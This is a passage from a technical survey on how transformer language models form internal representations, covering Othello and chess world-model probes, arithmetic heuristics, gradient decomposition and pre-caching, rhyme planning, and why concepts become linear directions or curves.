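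Vafa and colleagues suggest that networks in their tests merge states that allow the same next moves. Suppose a track has five positions, and each token means a step left, a step right or no move. Positions 2, 3 and 4 each allow all three tokens, so a network can treat them alike when it predicts the next one. But they allow different sequences of moves. For example, two steps right are legal from position 3 but not from position 4. Merging the positions doesn't necessarily make later predictions worse, because a transformer can look back at the earlier moves.

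To test this, the researchers gave every Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks further on a few labelled games. A network that works from the board should give the same label to two games that reach the same board, and should not consistently give the same label to different boards. On scales where 1 is perfect, the transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for separating different ones. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on Othello had made the network more likely to treat different boards alike.

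In every type of network tested, this happened more often when the boards had the same legal moves. When networks trained to output the whole board got it wrong, the board they produced often had exactly the right legal moves.

The merging is only partial. The networks in *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* kept positions separate even when the odds for the next move were the same. Rofin and colleagues found that OthelloGPT represents squares that don't affect the next move less accurately than other squares, but still better than chance. Those two studies examined activations, while Vafa and colleagues examined what networks do after further training. A network may represent a distinction that has little influence on how it learns a new task.

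### Arithmetic and fractured concepts

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) reported that the language models of the time did arithmetic with what it called a "bag of heuristics", even though arithmetic has exact rules and a single method could in principle handle every sum. Individual neurons responded to simple numerical patterns and raised the scores of answers that fit them. For 47 + 38, one neuron might raise the scores of answers between 80 and 89, and another the scores of answers ending in 5. Only 85 gets a higher score from both, so the two neurons together can select the correct answer without either one computing the sum.

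The real neurons are less tidy. One in layer 30 most strongly favours the tokens "5", "005" and "05", but its top ten also includes "948" and "891". The study attributed most of the models' accuracy on simple arithmetic to combinations of such neurons. A model that used the method taught in school should have parts that add and carry for any digits. A model that uses a bag of heuristics gets a sum right only when enough patterns overlap on the correct answer.

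A network that combines partial answers can also be using a single method, as the modular addition network does. Each of its five frequencies follows the same formula for every pair of numbers, whereas a neuron for answers in the eighties helps with only some sums. Whether each part works across the whole task is therefore a better sign of a single method than the number of parts.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) makes a broader claim, the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured if the network stores one concept in several disconnected pieces. It is entangled if those pieces affect behaviours that should be independent. In a network with a fractured concept of symmetry, for example, changing one side of a face might leave the other unchanged.

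The study's main evidence comes from small networks that each draw one picture. Some evolved on Picbreeder, a website where people repeatedly chose which variants to develop further, and these networks had well-organised internal parts. Networks trained by gradient descent to draw the same pictures were much more disorganised. This is weak evidence about language models, because a network that draws only one picture gains little from reusable parts. The transformers that learned a factored code for five independent sources are a counterexample, and they were trained on next-token prediction.

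### Evidence from chess and causal systems

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the Othello result to seven language models, which recovered the board with up to 99 percent accuracy. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) used chess, a harder test, in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They trained 24 transformers on chess games and then played against them, trying to force illegal moves. A network that had learned completely correct rules would never make an illegal move, however strange the game.

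None of the 24 networks passed. One, trained by ordinary next-token prediction on 10 million random games, made an illegal move in 67 percent of games against an opponent that moved at random, and in 97 percent against one that chose the legal move most likely to draw an illegal reply. Because these figures count games rather than moves, even a network whose moves were legal 99 percent of the time would make an illegal move in 53 percent of games in which it moved 75 times. The results rule out a perfect model of chess, but a fairly good one could produce them too.

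Training on random games gave no clear advantage against the random opponent. A network trained on 16 million human games made illegal moves in only 11 percent of its games against that opponent, though it may have won sooner and so had fewer chances to make a mistake.

Another opponent chose the moves that made a linear probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible. If the network relied on the board that the probe decoded, these moves should have caused more illegal moves than random play did. For the network trained on 10 million random games, they caused fewer, with a rate of 54 percent. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the boards decoded by their probes play no causal role in most of the networks. But their probes read only the last layer, by which point a network may have finished using the board. The successful edits in OthelloGPT changed several layers.

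Yehezkel Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, trained a model on real Othello and chess games and tested it on games made up of random legal moves. The model was more likely to predict a legal move when its attention contained a clear pattern of which earlier moves influenced which later ones, and this pattern was missing when it predicted illegal moves. The same network may therefore have a coherent representation in some games but not in others.

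The strongest reply comes from an experiment in which a network had to combine what it knew about a system with a general way of reasoning. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, created artificial systems of four variables, each of which could depend on the ones before it. Suppose that

*V*₂ = *V*₁ + 1 + noise

and that an observer sees *V*₁ = 2 and *V*₂ = 3.1. The noise must have been 0.1. If *V*₁ had been 0 instead, *V*₂ would have been 1.1. This is a counterfactual question, because it asks what would have happened in the same case if one thing had been different. Answering it requires the system's equations as well as a method for using them.

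Each system had ten weights that could be −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 systems. For most of them, the training text included both sample measurements, some taken after setting a variable to a chosen value, and answers to counterfactual questions. For 1,000 systems, it included only the measurements. A network that had learned each system's equations and a general method for answering counterfactual questions could answer them for these 1,000 systems, while a network with separate rules for each system would have no rule to use.

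The transformer answered almost perfectly. Its average error for the expected value of a variable was 0.016 on these systems and 0.017 on the others, compared with more than 2.2 for always guessing the overall average. Memorised answers can't explain this, and neither can rules that each work for only one system.

The internal evidence is less complete. Linear probes could read one of the ten weights with about 100 percent accuracy, but another with no more than 50 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Butkus and Kriegeskorte also give one example where they changed a weight inside the network and its answers changed as the equations predict. The network may store the other weights in a form that linear probes can't read, or it may have found a way to answer without representing each weight separately. The network also saw counterfactual answers for 58,049 systems of the same form,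 which is much more systematic practice than ordinary text provides.

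## Why networks represent facts the next token does not need

In the middle of an Othello game, many discs have no effect on which moves are legal next. OthelloGPT still represents the squares these discs occupy, but less accurately than the other squares. This result is between two extremes. A network that learned only rules for improving its next prediction would not need to track these discs, while one that tracked the full hidden state of the game would track all of them, because any disc can matter later.

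The first expectation assumes that only the loss on the next token shapes the activations at a given position. Rofin and colleagues show that two other signals shape them too. They call a feature useless for the next token if an optimal predictor could do without it at that position. A feature can be useless at one position and essential at another.

### Three parts of the gradient

Let *h* be the residual stream at position *i* after some layer. Each position *j* in a passage has its own loss, and *g*ⱼ is the gradient of that loss on the weights. Backpropagation finds it by adding up every path from the loss back to the weights. Now repeat the calculation while treating *h* as a constant, so that no error can pass back through it, and call the result *c*ⱼ, for "cut". The difference *g*ⱼ − *c*ⱼ then contains exactly the paths that run through *h*. This gives three parts:

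direct = *g*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ

pre-cached = Σ (*g*ⱼ − *c*ⱼ), over all positions *j* after *i*

shared = Σ *c*ⱼ, over all positions

The direct part comes from the prediction at position *i*. The pre-cached part comes from later predictions, because attention heads at later positions can read what the network computed at position *i*. The shared part contains every path that bypasses *h*, but it still affects *h* because all positions share the same weights.

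The three parts add up to the whole gradient, Σ *g*ⱼ, because the third line adds back every *c*ⱼ that the first two subtract. Positions before *i* can't attend forwards to *h*, so their *g*ⱼ and *c*ⱼ are equal and the first two lines don't need terms for them.

A network with a single weight *w* shows how this works. At each of two positions it computes *h* = *wx*, with *x* = 2 at the first and *x* = 3 at the second. Suppose that the first prediction doesn't depend on the first *h* at all. The second prediction uses both, and its loss has a derivative of −0.5 with respect to the first *h* and −0.2 with respect to the second. For the first position, the parts of the gradient on *w* are

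direct: 0 × 2 = 0

pre-cached: −0.5 × 2 = −1.0

shared: −0.2 × 3 = −0.6

The whole gradient is −1.6, so gradient descent increases *w* and with it the first *h*, even though the first prediction gains nothing.

### Two majority tasks

Rofin and colleagues tested the idea by training two-layer transformers with one or both of the extra signals removed. To remove the pre-cached part, they used myopic training, a method from *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* by Wu, Morris and Levine (2024). Myopic training blocks the gradient from each prediction to the activations at earlier positions but still lets attention read those activations. To limit the shared part, they gave the network one set of weights for the first half of each sequence and another for the second half.

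In the first task, each sequence starts with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, then repeats the most frequent one ten times. During the first half, the most frequent token so far is a useless feature for predicting the next token, which is random. Probes could still read this feature from ordinary networks. The probes did worst on networks that lacked both extra signals, and did better when either signal was restored. In the ordinary networks, the feature came mostly from the shared part during the first half. Predicting the second half requires this feature, and the weights that compute it there also compute it in the first half.

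In the second task, the second half of the sequence repeats whichever token most often followed the token "A". A natural solution uses one layer to mark every token that comes right after an "A" and a second layer to count the marked tokens. The mark doesn't help predict the next token at any position, so it gets no direct training signal, and reusing weights can't supply one. Myopic networks got the first answer right only 76 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent or more for the other networks, because the two-layer circuit could not develop without the pre-cached signal.

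### OthelloGPT's uneven board

Removing a signal changes the whole course of training, so Rofin and colleagues also measured what each part contributed to a feature during ordinary training. They first trained a network and fitted a probe with direction *v*. They then repeated the training with the same starting weights and the same order of examples, and at each step calculated the mismatch

*R* = ½ (*v*·*h* now − *v*·*h* at the end of training)²

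If the probe reads 0.2 now and will read 1.0 at the end, the mismatch is 0.32. A part of the gradient has positive influence if a step along it reduces the mismatch. For small steps, the influences of the three parts over all of training roughly add up to the mismatch at the start.

They applied this to a six-layer OthelloGPT and counted a disc as relevant if changing its colour would change the set of legal moves. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals for the total influence of each part.

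| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For squares that don't affect the next move, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, while the other two influences are positive. The influence from shared weights is probably the larger of those two. A disc that is irrelevant now may be relevant in another position, and the weights that learned to track it in that position are also used in this one. Squares that do affect the next move also receive the direct influence, which explains why the network represents them better.

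This also helps explain why networks tend to merge boards with the same legal moves, as Vafa and colleagues found. Such boards often differ in squares that are irrelevant to the next move, and the network represents those squares less reliably. But the measurements are rough. They come from one training run, 16 central squares and every fourth move, and they varied a lot during the game. The interval for the direct influence on irrelevant squares is also wide enough to include a contribution as large as the pre-cached one.

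So proponents of the local-rules view can't infer from the form of the loss that a network will store only what it needs to predict the next token. But the extra signals don't guarantee a complete hidden state either, because they may be weak and a transformer can often look up earlier tokens instead of storing a summary of them. The signals also don't determine how the network computes what it stores, since either a collection of local rules or a single consistent procedure could produce the representation of an irrelevant disc.

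The gap between relevant and irrelevant squares widened in deeper layers. One architectural reason is that no attention head reads the residual stream after the last layer, so the pre-cached part there is exactly zero. Information that matters only for later tokens can survive in the final layer, but keeping it there doesn't improve any later prediction. This fits the random-bits experiment of Shai and colleagues, where the final layer had lost much of the belief state.

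Training on tokens further ahead changes this, because later tokens then contribute to the loss at the current position. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on routes through networks of 100 points. They compared final-layer vectors for pairs of situations with different next tokens but the same token two steps ahead. The cosine similarity of these pairs exceeded that of random pairs by only 0.027 with next-token training, but by 0.210 with training on the next two tokens.

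The extra targets can also teach false connections. Zhong and colleagues trained a simple linear model on two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E. When it also had to predict two steps ahead, the model strengthened a step from A to D that never occurred in the data, because C and D both led to E.

### Stories and web text

In natural text, it is harder to tell which features the network needs to predict the next token. A word's part of speech, for example, helps predict the next word and may also help predict later ones. Wu and colleagues call such features breadcrumbs: the network computes them for the present prediction, and they happen to help at later positions. They use the term pre-caching only for features the network computes because they will help later, even if they don't help now.

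The first experiment used a task that rewards pre-caching. At each step the network receives a random number *x*. With probability *p*, the correct output is the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers. Otherwise, it is the current number. The sine of the current number never helps at the current step, but a small network has difficulty calculating all ten sines at once when they are needed. Ordinary two-layer transformers calculated each sine as its number arrived. They learned to do this even when *p* was 0.01, which gave each sine about a 90 percent chance of never being needed. Their loss, divided by *p*, was 0.096. For myopic networks it was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero.

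On ordinary text, blocking the later signals did much less harm. When Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 on web text in the usual way, it reached a loss of 3.28. The myopic version reached 3.40, and a version that couldn't use earlier tokens reached 5.33. So features learned for the immediate prediction provided about 94 percent of the benefit of reading the context.

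Wu and colleagues also measured how much accuracy the ordinary network lost at each position by computing information for later ones. They trained a second network that read its information about earlier tokens from the finished ordinary network, so that its own computation at each position was trained only to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary network's.

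Rofin and colleagues found a much larger effect in four-layer networks trained on children's stories. Myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, so the networks gave the correct token less than half as much probability on average. But probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well on the myopic and ordinary networks. In ordinary training, the direct part contributed more to these features than the pre-cached part in every layer. Learning simple syntax apparently doesn't depend on signals from later tokens.

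One feature did depend on them, the token's position in the full story. The networks received excerpts of 64 tokens, and probes tested for this position. In the two middle layers, the pre-cached part contributed more to the feature than the direct part. The pre-cached contribution appeared partway through training, which suggests that a circuit using the feature had formed.

The loss gaps in the two studies, 0.76 in one and 0.12 in the other, are not directly comparable because the networks, texts and versions of myopic training differ. In Wu and colleagues' version, later losses still train the weights that turn earlier activations into keys and values. Rofin and colleagues' version, as they describe it, blocks that signal too. Their networks may therefore have lost some of their ability to look up earlier tokens, as well as the training pressure to prepare for later ones, which makes their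 result weaker evidence that coherent stories require pre-caching.

Wu and colleagues also compared Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. From 70 million weights upwards, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size. But these models had already gone through ordinary training, and the experiment only trained them further on 10 million short sequences, so it doesn't show how well a large network would do if it were trained myopically from the start.

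### Estimating the parts in a finished model

Retraining a large language model to measure gradients at every step is usually too expensive. For Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues instead estimated the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence from the finished model. They took features from a sparse autoencoder, removed one feature at a single token, and measured how much each later prediction changed. Their measure of change, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical. The estimate is

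*Q* = (total change in predictions after the next one) / (change in the next prediction)

If removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.02 and later predictions by a total of 0.08, *Q* is 4, which means the feature mostly affects later predictions.

This works because a small change Δ in the stream *h* changes each loss by about Δ · (the gradient of that loss with respect to *h*). The direct and pre-cached influences on the feature contain the same products, so most other factors cancel in the ratio. If the model's probabilities match the true ones, the average rise in loss equals the divergence.

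This approximation applies only near the finished model, so *Q* would not show whether a feature developed because it helped later predictions and became useful for the next token only afterwards. The estimate also leaves out the shared part, since those paths don't pass through *h*.

Among 14,565 features, those with very high or very low *Q* were more often related to code or the formal structure of text. A feature for class and method definitions had the highest value, about 13,700, while a feature for web-page code that refers to scripts and style sheets had one of the lowest, 0.002. Amplifying features with high *Q* made the model write more code and punctuation. This is plausible because the opening of a definition restricts what can follow for many lines.

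### Look-ahead and planning

Researchers can often predict tokens several steps ahead from a model's activations. If the model had stored this information specifically for later use, pre-cached features should contribute most to such predictions. Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps from Gemma 2's residual stream to tokens up to five steps ahead and measured how much each feature contributed. Features with higher *Q* contributed less. Most of the information about later tokens therefore came from features that also mattered for the next token, which is consistent with the breadcrumbs explanation.

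Rofin and colleagues' conclusion that look-ahead doesn't come from implicit planning is too broad. A linear map trained on varied text learns what helps on average, so a model could plan in a few kinds of text without much effect on the result. Ma and Rui (2026) found in *Where's the Plan?* that probes on general text did no better than word frequencies at predicting a token eight steps ahead. But in rhyming couplets, probes at the line break could identify the coming rhyme word about eight tokens before it appeared.

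In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a representation of a future word as a plan only if it causes the model to produce that word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. They gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the correct article is "an" because "accountant" comes next. Only the model with 14 billion weights reliably chose "an". It had features for "accountant" that were active before the article, and switching them off made "an" less likely. In smaller models that got such sentences wrong, amplifying the corresponding features fivefold often corrected the article.

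This meets their definition of planning, but learning it requires no signal from later tokens. The next token is the article, and predicting it correctly depends on the noun, so the direct part of the gradient can train the feature for "accountant". The result is therefore compatible with what Rofin and colleagues found in Gemma 2.

Rhymes are a better test because the last word of a line is several tokens away. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The researchers changed the activations at the end of a couplet's first line, pushing them from one rhyme towards another, and the models then tended to end the second line with the new rhyme. The researchers then removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the models to complete the second line again. The models still often supplied the new rhyme, which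 shows that it had influenced the words leading up to it.

Hanna and Ameisen didn't find this in Qwen-3. Changing the rhyme features altered the final word in the larger models, but the words before it didn't make the new rhyme any more likely than the original words did. Their test differed in that they kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it completed the line, which may have hidden a smaller effect of the wording.

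A model can also take a rhyme into account without storing a plan, because each later position can attend to the last word of the first line. To test whether models use a stored plan, Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63 percent of the time. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did, even though probes could decode the rhyme at the line break in both. Those two models depended on the last word of the first line throughout. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads carried most of the rhyme information from that word to the line break.

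Maar and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B also used the line break, so size alone doesn't determine whether a model does this. The task also matters. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that small networks trained on artificial grammars held information mainly about the next few tokens, while networks trained to find paths held a comparatively large amount about later steps.

None of these experiments traced the gradients that produced the plans, so it is unknown whether the rhyme at Gemma's line break developed through the pre-cached or the shared part. Hanna and Ameisen suggest why such planning is rare. In next-token training, the text always supplies the correct token, whatever the model predicted. A model that wrongly predicts "a" still gets "an" as input before it has to predict "accountant", so its mistake doesn't make the later prediction harder. In reinforcement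 learning on its own text, a model has to continue from its mistakes, which may put more pressure on it to plan.

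## Why concepts often become straight directions

Linear probes, which look for straight directions, work for a wide range of concepts, from sentiment to the discs on an Othello board. A network could instead represent a concept, such as the gender of a character, as a curve or in a scrambled code that no linear probe could read. Researchers disagree about why straight directions are so common. The training objective may require them, because softmax turns dot products into probabilities. The data may produce them, if a concept affects the text in the same way wherever it occurs. Or gradient descent may favour them among the many solutions that predict equally well.

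### The hypothesis and how to measure it

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, which covers every concept a network uses, from a weak version, which covers only some. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak version can't be refuted because its defenders can always reply that it doesn't cover the concept that failed. Lee and colleagues therefore propose stating the hypothesis for one concept, model, layer and dataset at a time. The dataset matters a great deal. For example, GloVe, a set of word vectors, solved 75 percent of the analogies in one test but less than 30 percent in a larger one.

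A concept has a straight direction if changing it moves the activations the same way in every setting. Suppose a network processes squares and circles, each of them red or blue. Subtracting the average activation for red circles from that for red squares gives the direction of shape among red things, and the same subtraction with blue shapes gives its direction among blue things. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, use the cosine between these two directions to measure their alignment. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

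Alignment affects how well a probe trained on red objects works on blue ones. If the noise is roughly normal, its error rate is about

Φ(−*k* × alignment)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *k* is half the distance between the two blue averages divided by the noise. If *k* is 2, the probe errs on 2 percent of blue objects when the alignment is 1, 16 percent when it is 0.5, and 50 percent when it is 0.

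### Parallel directions from equal odds

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, model text as generated from hidden yes-or-no concepts. A context settles some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" establishes that the person is royal but not their gender, so the next token could be "king" or "queen".

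Under softmax, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds. If *u*(king) is the output vector for "king", a model with the right probabilities satisfies

*h* · (*u*(king) − *u*(queen)) = log(*P*(king) / *P*(queen))

Suppose that gender is independent of all other concepts. Then in every context that leaves gender open, the odds of male to female are the same for rulers as for other people. So *u*(king) − *u*(queen) has the same dot product with the hidden vector of each such context as *u*(man) − *u*(woman) does. The two differences are therefore identical within the space that those hidden vectors span.

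In this argument, straight directions result from the objective, which ties dot products to log-odds, and the data, which make the odds equal, regardless of how training reached the weights. But few real concepts are independent, and the argument doesn't apply when the context determines gender, because one of the probabilities is then zero and its logarithm is infinite.

Gradient descent matters in exactly those contexts. If the context makes clear that the ruler is a woman, "king" never follows, so its score keeps falling relative to that of "queen". Let *v* = *u*(queen) − *u*(king), and let *f* and *m* be the hidden vectors for a female and a male context. Jiang and colleagues simplify this part of the loss to

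exp(−*v*·*f*) + exp(*v*·*m*)

Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of *f* to *v* and subtracts a multiple of *m*. The sum of these steps grows without limit, so the starting value of *v* matters less and less. In the end, *v* points in the direction that separates *f* from *m* by the widest margin. The difference between "woman" and "man" is updated with the same two context vectors, so it ends up pointing the same way.

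The proof covers one concept, a simplified loss and unlimited training. Jiang and colleagues also ran simulations with three to seven concepts that depended on each other at random, and the average cosines ranged from 0.97 to almost 1. Independence can't explain these results, so they support a role for gradient descent. But they don't show how large that role is, because all the networks learned by gradient descent or a closely related method.

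In LLaMA-2, the directions for word pairs that differed in the same concept were partly aligned, though less so than in the simulations. Directions for different concepts were almost perpendicular, but this is weak evidence because, as Lee and colleagues point out, random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular too.

### Hidden vectors as log-probabilities

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, drop the assumption that concepts are independent. They assume that the context *x* and the next token *y* are related only through *c*, a full combination of concept values. Bayes' rule then gives, for every *c*,

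*P*(*y*|*x*) = *P*(*y*|*c*) *P*(*c*|*x*) / *P*(*c*|*x*,*y*)

Taking logarithms and averaging over *c*, with weights *P*(*c*|*y*), gives

log *P*(*y*|*x*) = (a constant for token *y*) + Σ *P*(*c*|*y*) log *P*(*c*|*x*) − Σ *P*(*c*|*y*) log *P*(*c*|*x*,*y*)

The first sum is linear in the log-posteriors, the logarithms of the probabilities of each combination given the context. The second sum is an error term. Softmax makes the left side equal to *h*·*u*(*y*) minus a term that is the same for every token, and subtracting the equation for a reference token removes that term. With as many such equations as *h* has dimensions, one can solve for *h*:

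*h* = *A* × (log-posteriors) + *b* − error

*A* and *b* are the same for every context. If a concept has two values and everything else stays fixed, *h* moves along one direction, in proportion to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of one of the values. Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 moves *h* by 2.2 units, and raising *p* from 0.9 to 0.99 moves *h* by another 2.4.

The derivation requires correct predictions and output vectors varied enough for the equations to have a solution. To keep the error small, the context and the next token must together almost determine the concepts, and the probabilities *P*(*c*|*x*,*y*) must not differ greatly between tokens. Each token alone must also reveal little about the concepts, so that *P*(*c*|*y*) is nearly the same for all tokens. But the differences in *P*(*c*|*y*) also multiply the log-posteriors, so making them small shrinks the signal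 along with the error.

The conditions don't hold for sources such as Mess3, where the context and the next token don't determine the hidden state. The result therefore doesn't conflict with Shai and colleagues' finding that activations for Mess3 were linear in the probabilities rather than in their logarithms.

In this derivation, as in the argument from equal odds, straight directions result from the objective and the data, since gradient descent only has to reach the right probabilities. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a theorem with a similar implication. Under certain conditions, if several models give the same output probabilities, a linear property holds in all of them or in none.

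But the objective can't explain partial alignment, because an invertible matrix can transform the hidden vectors without affecting the predictions. Parallel directions stay parallel, but other angles can change. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but stretching the first coordinate threefold turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose cosine is 0.8. A cosine of 0.8 therefore has to come from something other than the predictions, such as the path training took. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the related point that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

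Liu and colleagues tested their account on 27 two-valued concepts in several families of language models. For each concept, they compared the weights of a linear probe with the differences in activations between the two words in each pair. As predicted, each probe lined up much better with its own concept's direction than with those of other concepts. The test is lenient because they trained the probes on the same word pairs, and a probe that separates pairs will usually point along the differences between them.

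The same theory led to a method for finding concepts without labels. In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) note that sparse autoencoders treat a value near zero as a sign that a feature is absent. If activations are mixtures of log-posteriors, zero means certainty, since log 1 = 0. Their method therefore tries to unmix the activations so that only a few values are large after exponentiation. Because the exponential can make training unstable, they used smoother substitutes in practice.

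The best version's features correlated with supervised probes' estimates at about 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders. On 113 classification tasks with few training examples, its advantage was not statistically significant. The support for the theory is modest, because many different unmixings reproduce the same activations and the method needs the extra assumption of sparsity to choose one.

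All of these derivations apply to the vector just before the unembedding. Yet Lee and colleagues report that linear probes and steering usually work best in the middle layers, such as layer 15 of a 28-layer model. Why this happens is an open problem, and the softmax alone can't explain it.

### The alignment law

Yang and colleagues instead calculate how alignment changes during training. In the example with shapes, let *s* be +1 for squares and −1 for circles, and let *c* be +1 for red and −1 for blue. The average activation for each kind of object is

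*m* + *s* **a** + *c* **b** + *sc* **d**

Changing the shape from circle to square moves the activations by 2(**a** + **d**) among red objects and by 2(**a** − **d**) among blue ones. So **a** is the part of the shape's effect that is the same for both colours, and **d** is the part that reverses. If **a** and **d** are perpendicular,

alignment = (|**a**|² − |**d**|²) / (|**a**|² + |**d**|²) = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν)

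where ν = |**d**|²/|**a**|² is the noise ratio. The inputs and the training targets each have a noise ratio of their own.

The basic model is a network with two layers that only multiply, trained on squared error. The output layer is always at its best setting for the current hidden layer. As in the networks of Saxe and colleagues, each pattern then grows separately. If a pattern has strength *x* in the inputs, *y* in the targets and *q* in the hidden layer,

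d*q*/d*t* = 2γ*xyq* / (1 + γ*q*)²

where a larger γ means a weaker penalty on the output weights. Late in training, *q* is large and the right side is close to 2*xy*/(γ*q*). It follows that *q*² grows in proportion to *xy*, and *q* in proportion to √(*xy*). The noise ratio in the hidden layer therefore approaches

*r* = √(input noise ratio × target noise ratio)

and the final alignment is (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*). If the ratios are 0.5 for the inputs and 0.08 for the targets, *r* = √0.04 = 0.2 and the final alignment is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. This lies between the alignment of the inputs, 0.33, and that of the targets, 0.85. If either the inputs or the targets are free of this noise, the final alignment is perfect.

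In this model, the data determine the final alignment, and gradient descent determines how the model reaches it. While *q* is small, each pattern grows exponentially at a rate proportional to *xy*. In the example, the part that reverses with colour grows at 4 percent of the rate of the consistent part. If the two start equal, by the time the consistent part has grown 100-fold, the reversing part has grown 1.2-fold, and the alignment is about 0.98. The alignment later falls towards 0.67 as the reversing part grows.

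Smaller starting weights make this early phase longer and bring its peak alignment closer to 1. With very large starting weights, alignment never rises above its final value. If training stops early enough, a network can therefore have straighter directions than it would after further training on the same data, which is evidence that gradient descent is one cause of the straightness.

Depth also matters. With *L* hidden layers that start in balance, the noise ratio in the last one approaches

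(input noise ratio)^(1/(*L*+1)) × (target noise ratio)^(*L*/(*L*+1))

The final alignment in the example rises from 0.67 to 0.79 with four hidden layers instead of one. Depth helps only if the targets are cleaner than the inputs. That may not be true of next-token prediction, because the target is a random draw from the tokens that could have followed, as Yang and colleagues note.

Their experiments with small image networks agreed with these predictions, even though the networks broke several of the theory's assumptions. On pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres, larger starting weights lowered the highest alignment reached during training, and deeper networks ended with better alignment.

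Nonlinear functions tend to weaken alignment. Yang and colleagues prove that in very wide networks, a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never increases positive alignment. The same holds for erf, an S-shaped function. ReLU also makes the final alignment depend more on the inputs and less on the targets, so clean targets no longer guarantee perfect alignment.

To check this in large models, the researchers removed the nonlinear function from one MLP at a time. They tested the language model Gemma 4 on 18 translation concepts, such as English to Spanish, each with 80 word pairs. In its last layer, the average cosine between the pairs' directions rose from 0.207 to 0.242, and it increased for every concept. Probe accuracy on unseen pairs rose from 94.4 to 95.3 percent and fell for only one concept. In DINOv3, an image model, the alignment of shape improved or stayed the same in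 every layer.

Probes can evidently work well when alignment is low. If the parts specific to each word pair are unrelated, a cosine of 0.2 between two differences means that these parts make up about four-fifths of each difference's squared length. Averaging over the 40 training pairs mostly cancels them out and leaves the shared direction.

These checks support the claim about nonlinear functions, but they don't show where the directions came from, because both models were already trained. The law covers two concepts learned with squared error, while language models learn many concepts with cross-entropy. Nobody has yet measured the two noise ratios for a concept in text and compared the predicted alignment with the alignment in a language model.

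### Circles and curves

The log-posterior result implies a single direction only for concepts with two values. A concept with seven values, such as the day of the week, can occupy up to six dimensions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days and the months in circles. Karkada and colleagues trace this shape to co-occurrence in the training text.

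A circle takes up two dimensions, but so can two separate concepts. To distinguish these cases, Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude can vary roughly independently, so they count as two features. On a circle of radius 1, if the first coordinate is 1, the second must be 0, so the circle counts as one feature. Interventions showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday. This refutes the strong version of the hypothesis if that version requires every feature to be one-dimensional.

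But the points between the days of the week may not mean anything. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the activations of Llama-3.1-8B around the circle in an early layer. The output changed little near each day and quickly in between, as if there were seven separate states. Mentioning a time of day shifted the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours.

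Days of the week are discrete values, so a continuous quantity may behave differently. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that moving along the curves for colour and temperature changed models' answers smoothly.

The number of characters in a line of text is another case where one dimension isn't enough. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of fixed width. The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95 percent of their variation. A linear probe could still read the count almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.985), so a probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model represents a concept as a straight direction. Replacing the activations within those six dimensions with the averages for another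 count changed where the model broke the line.

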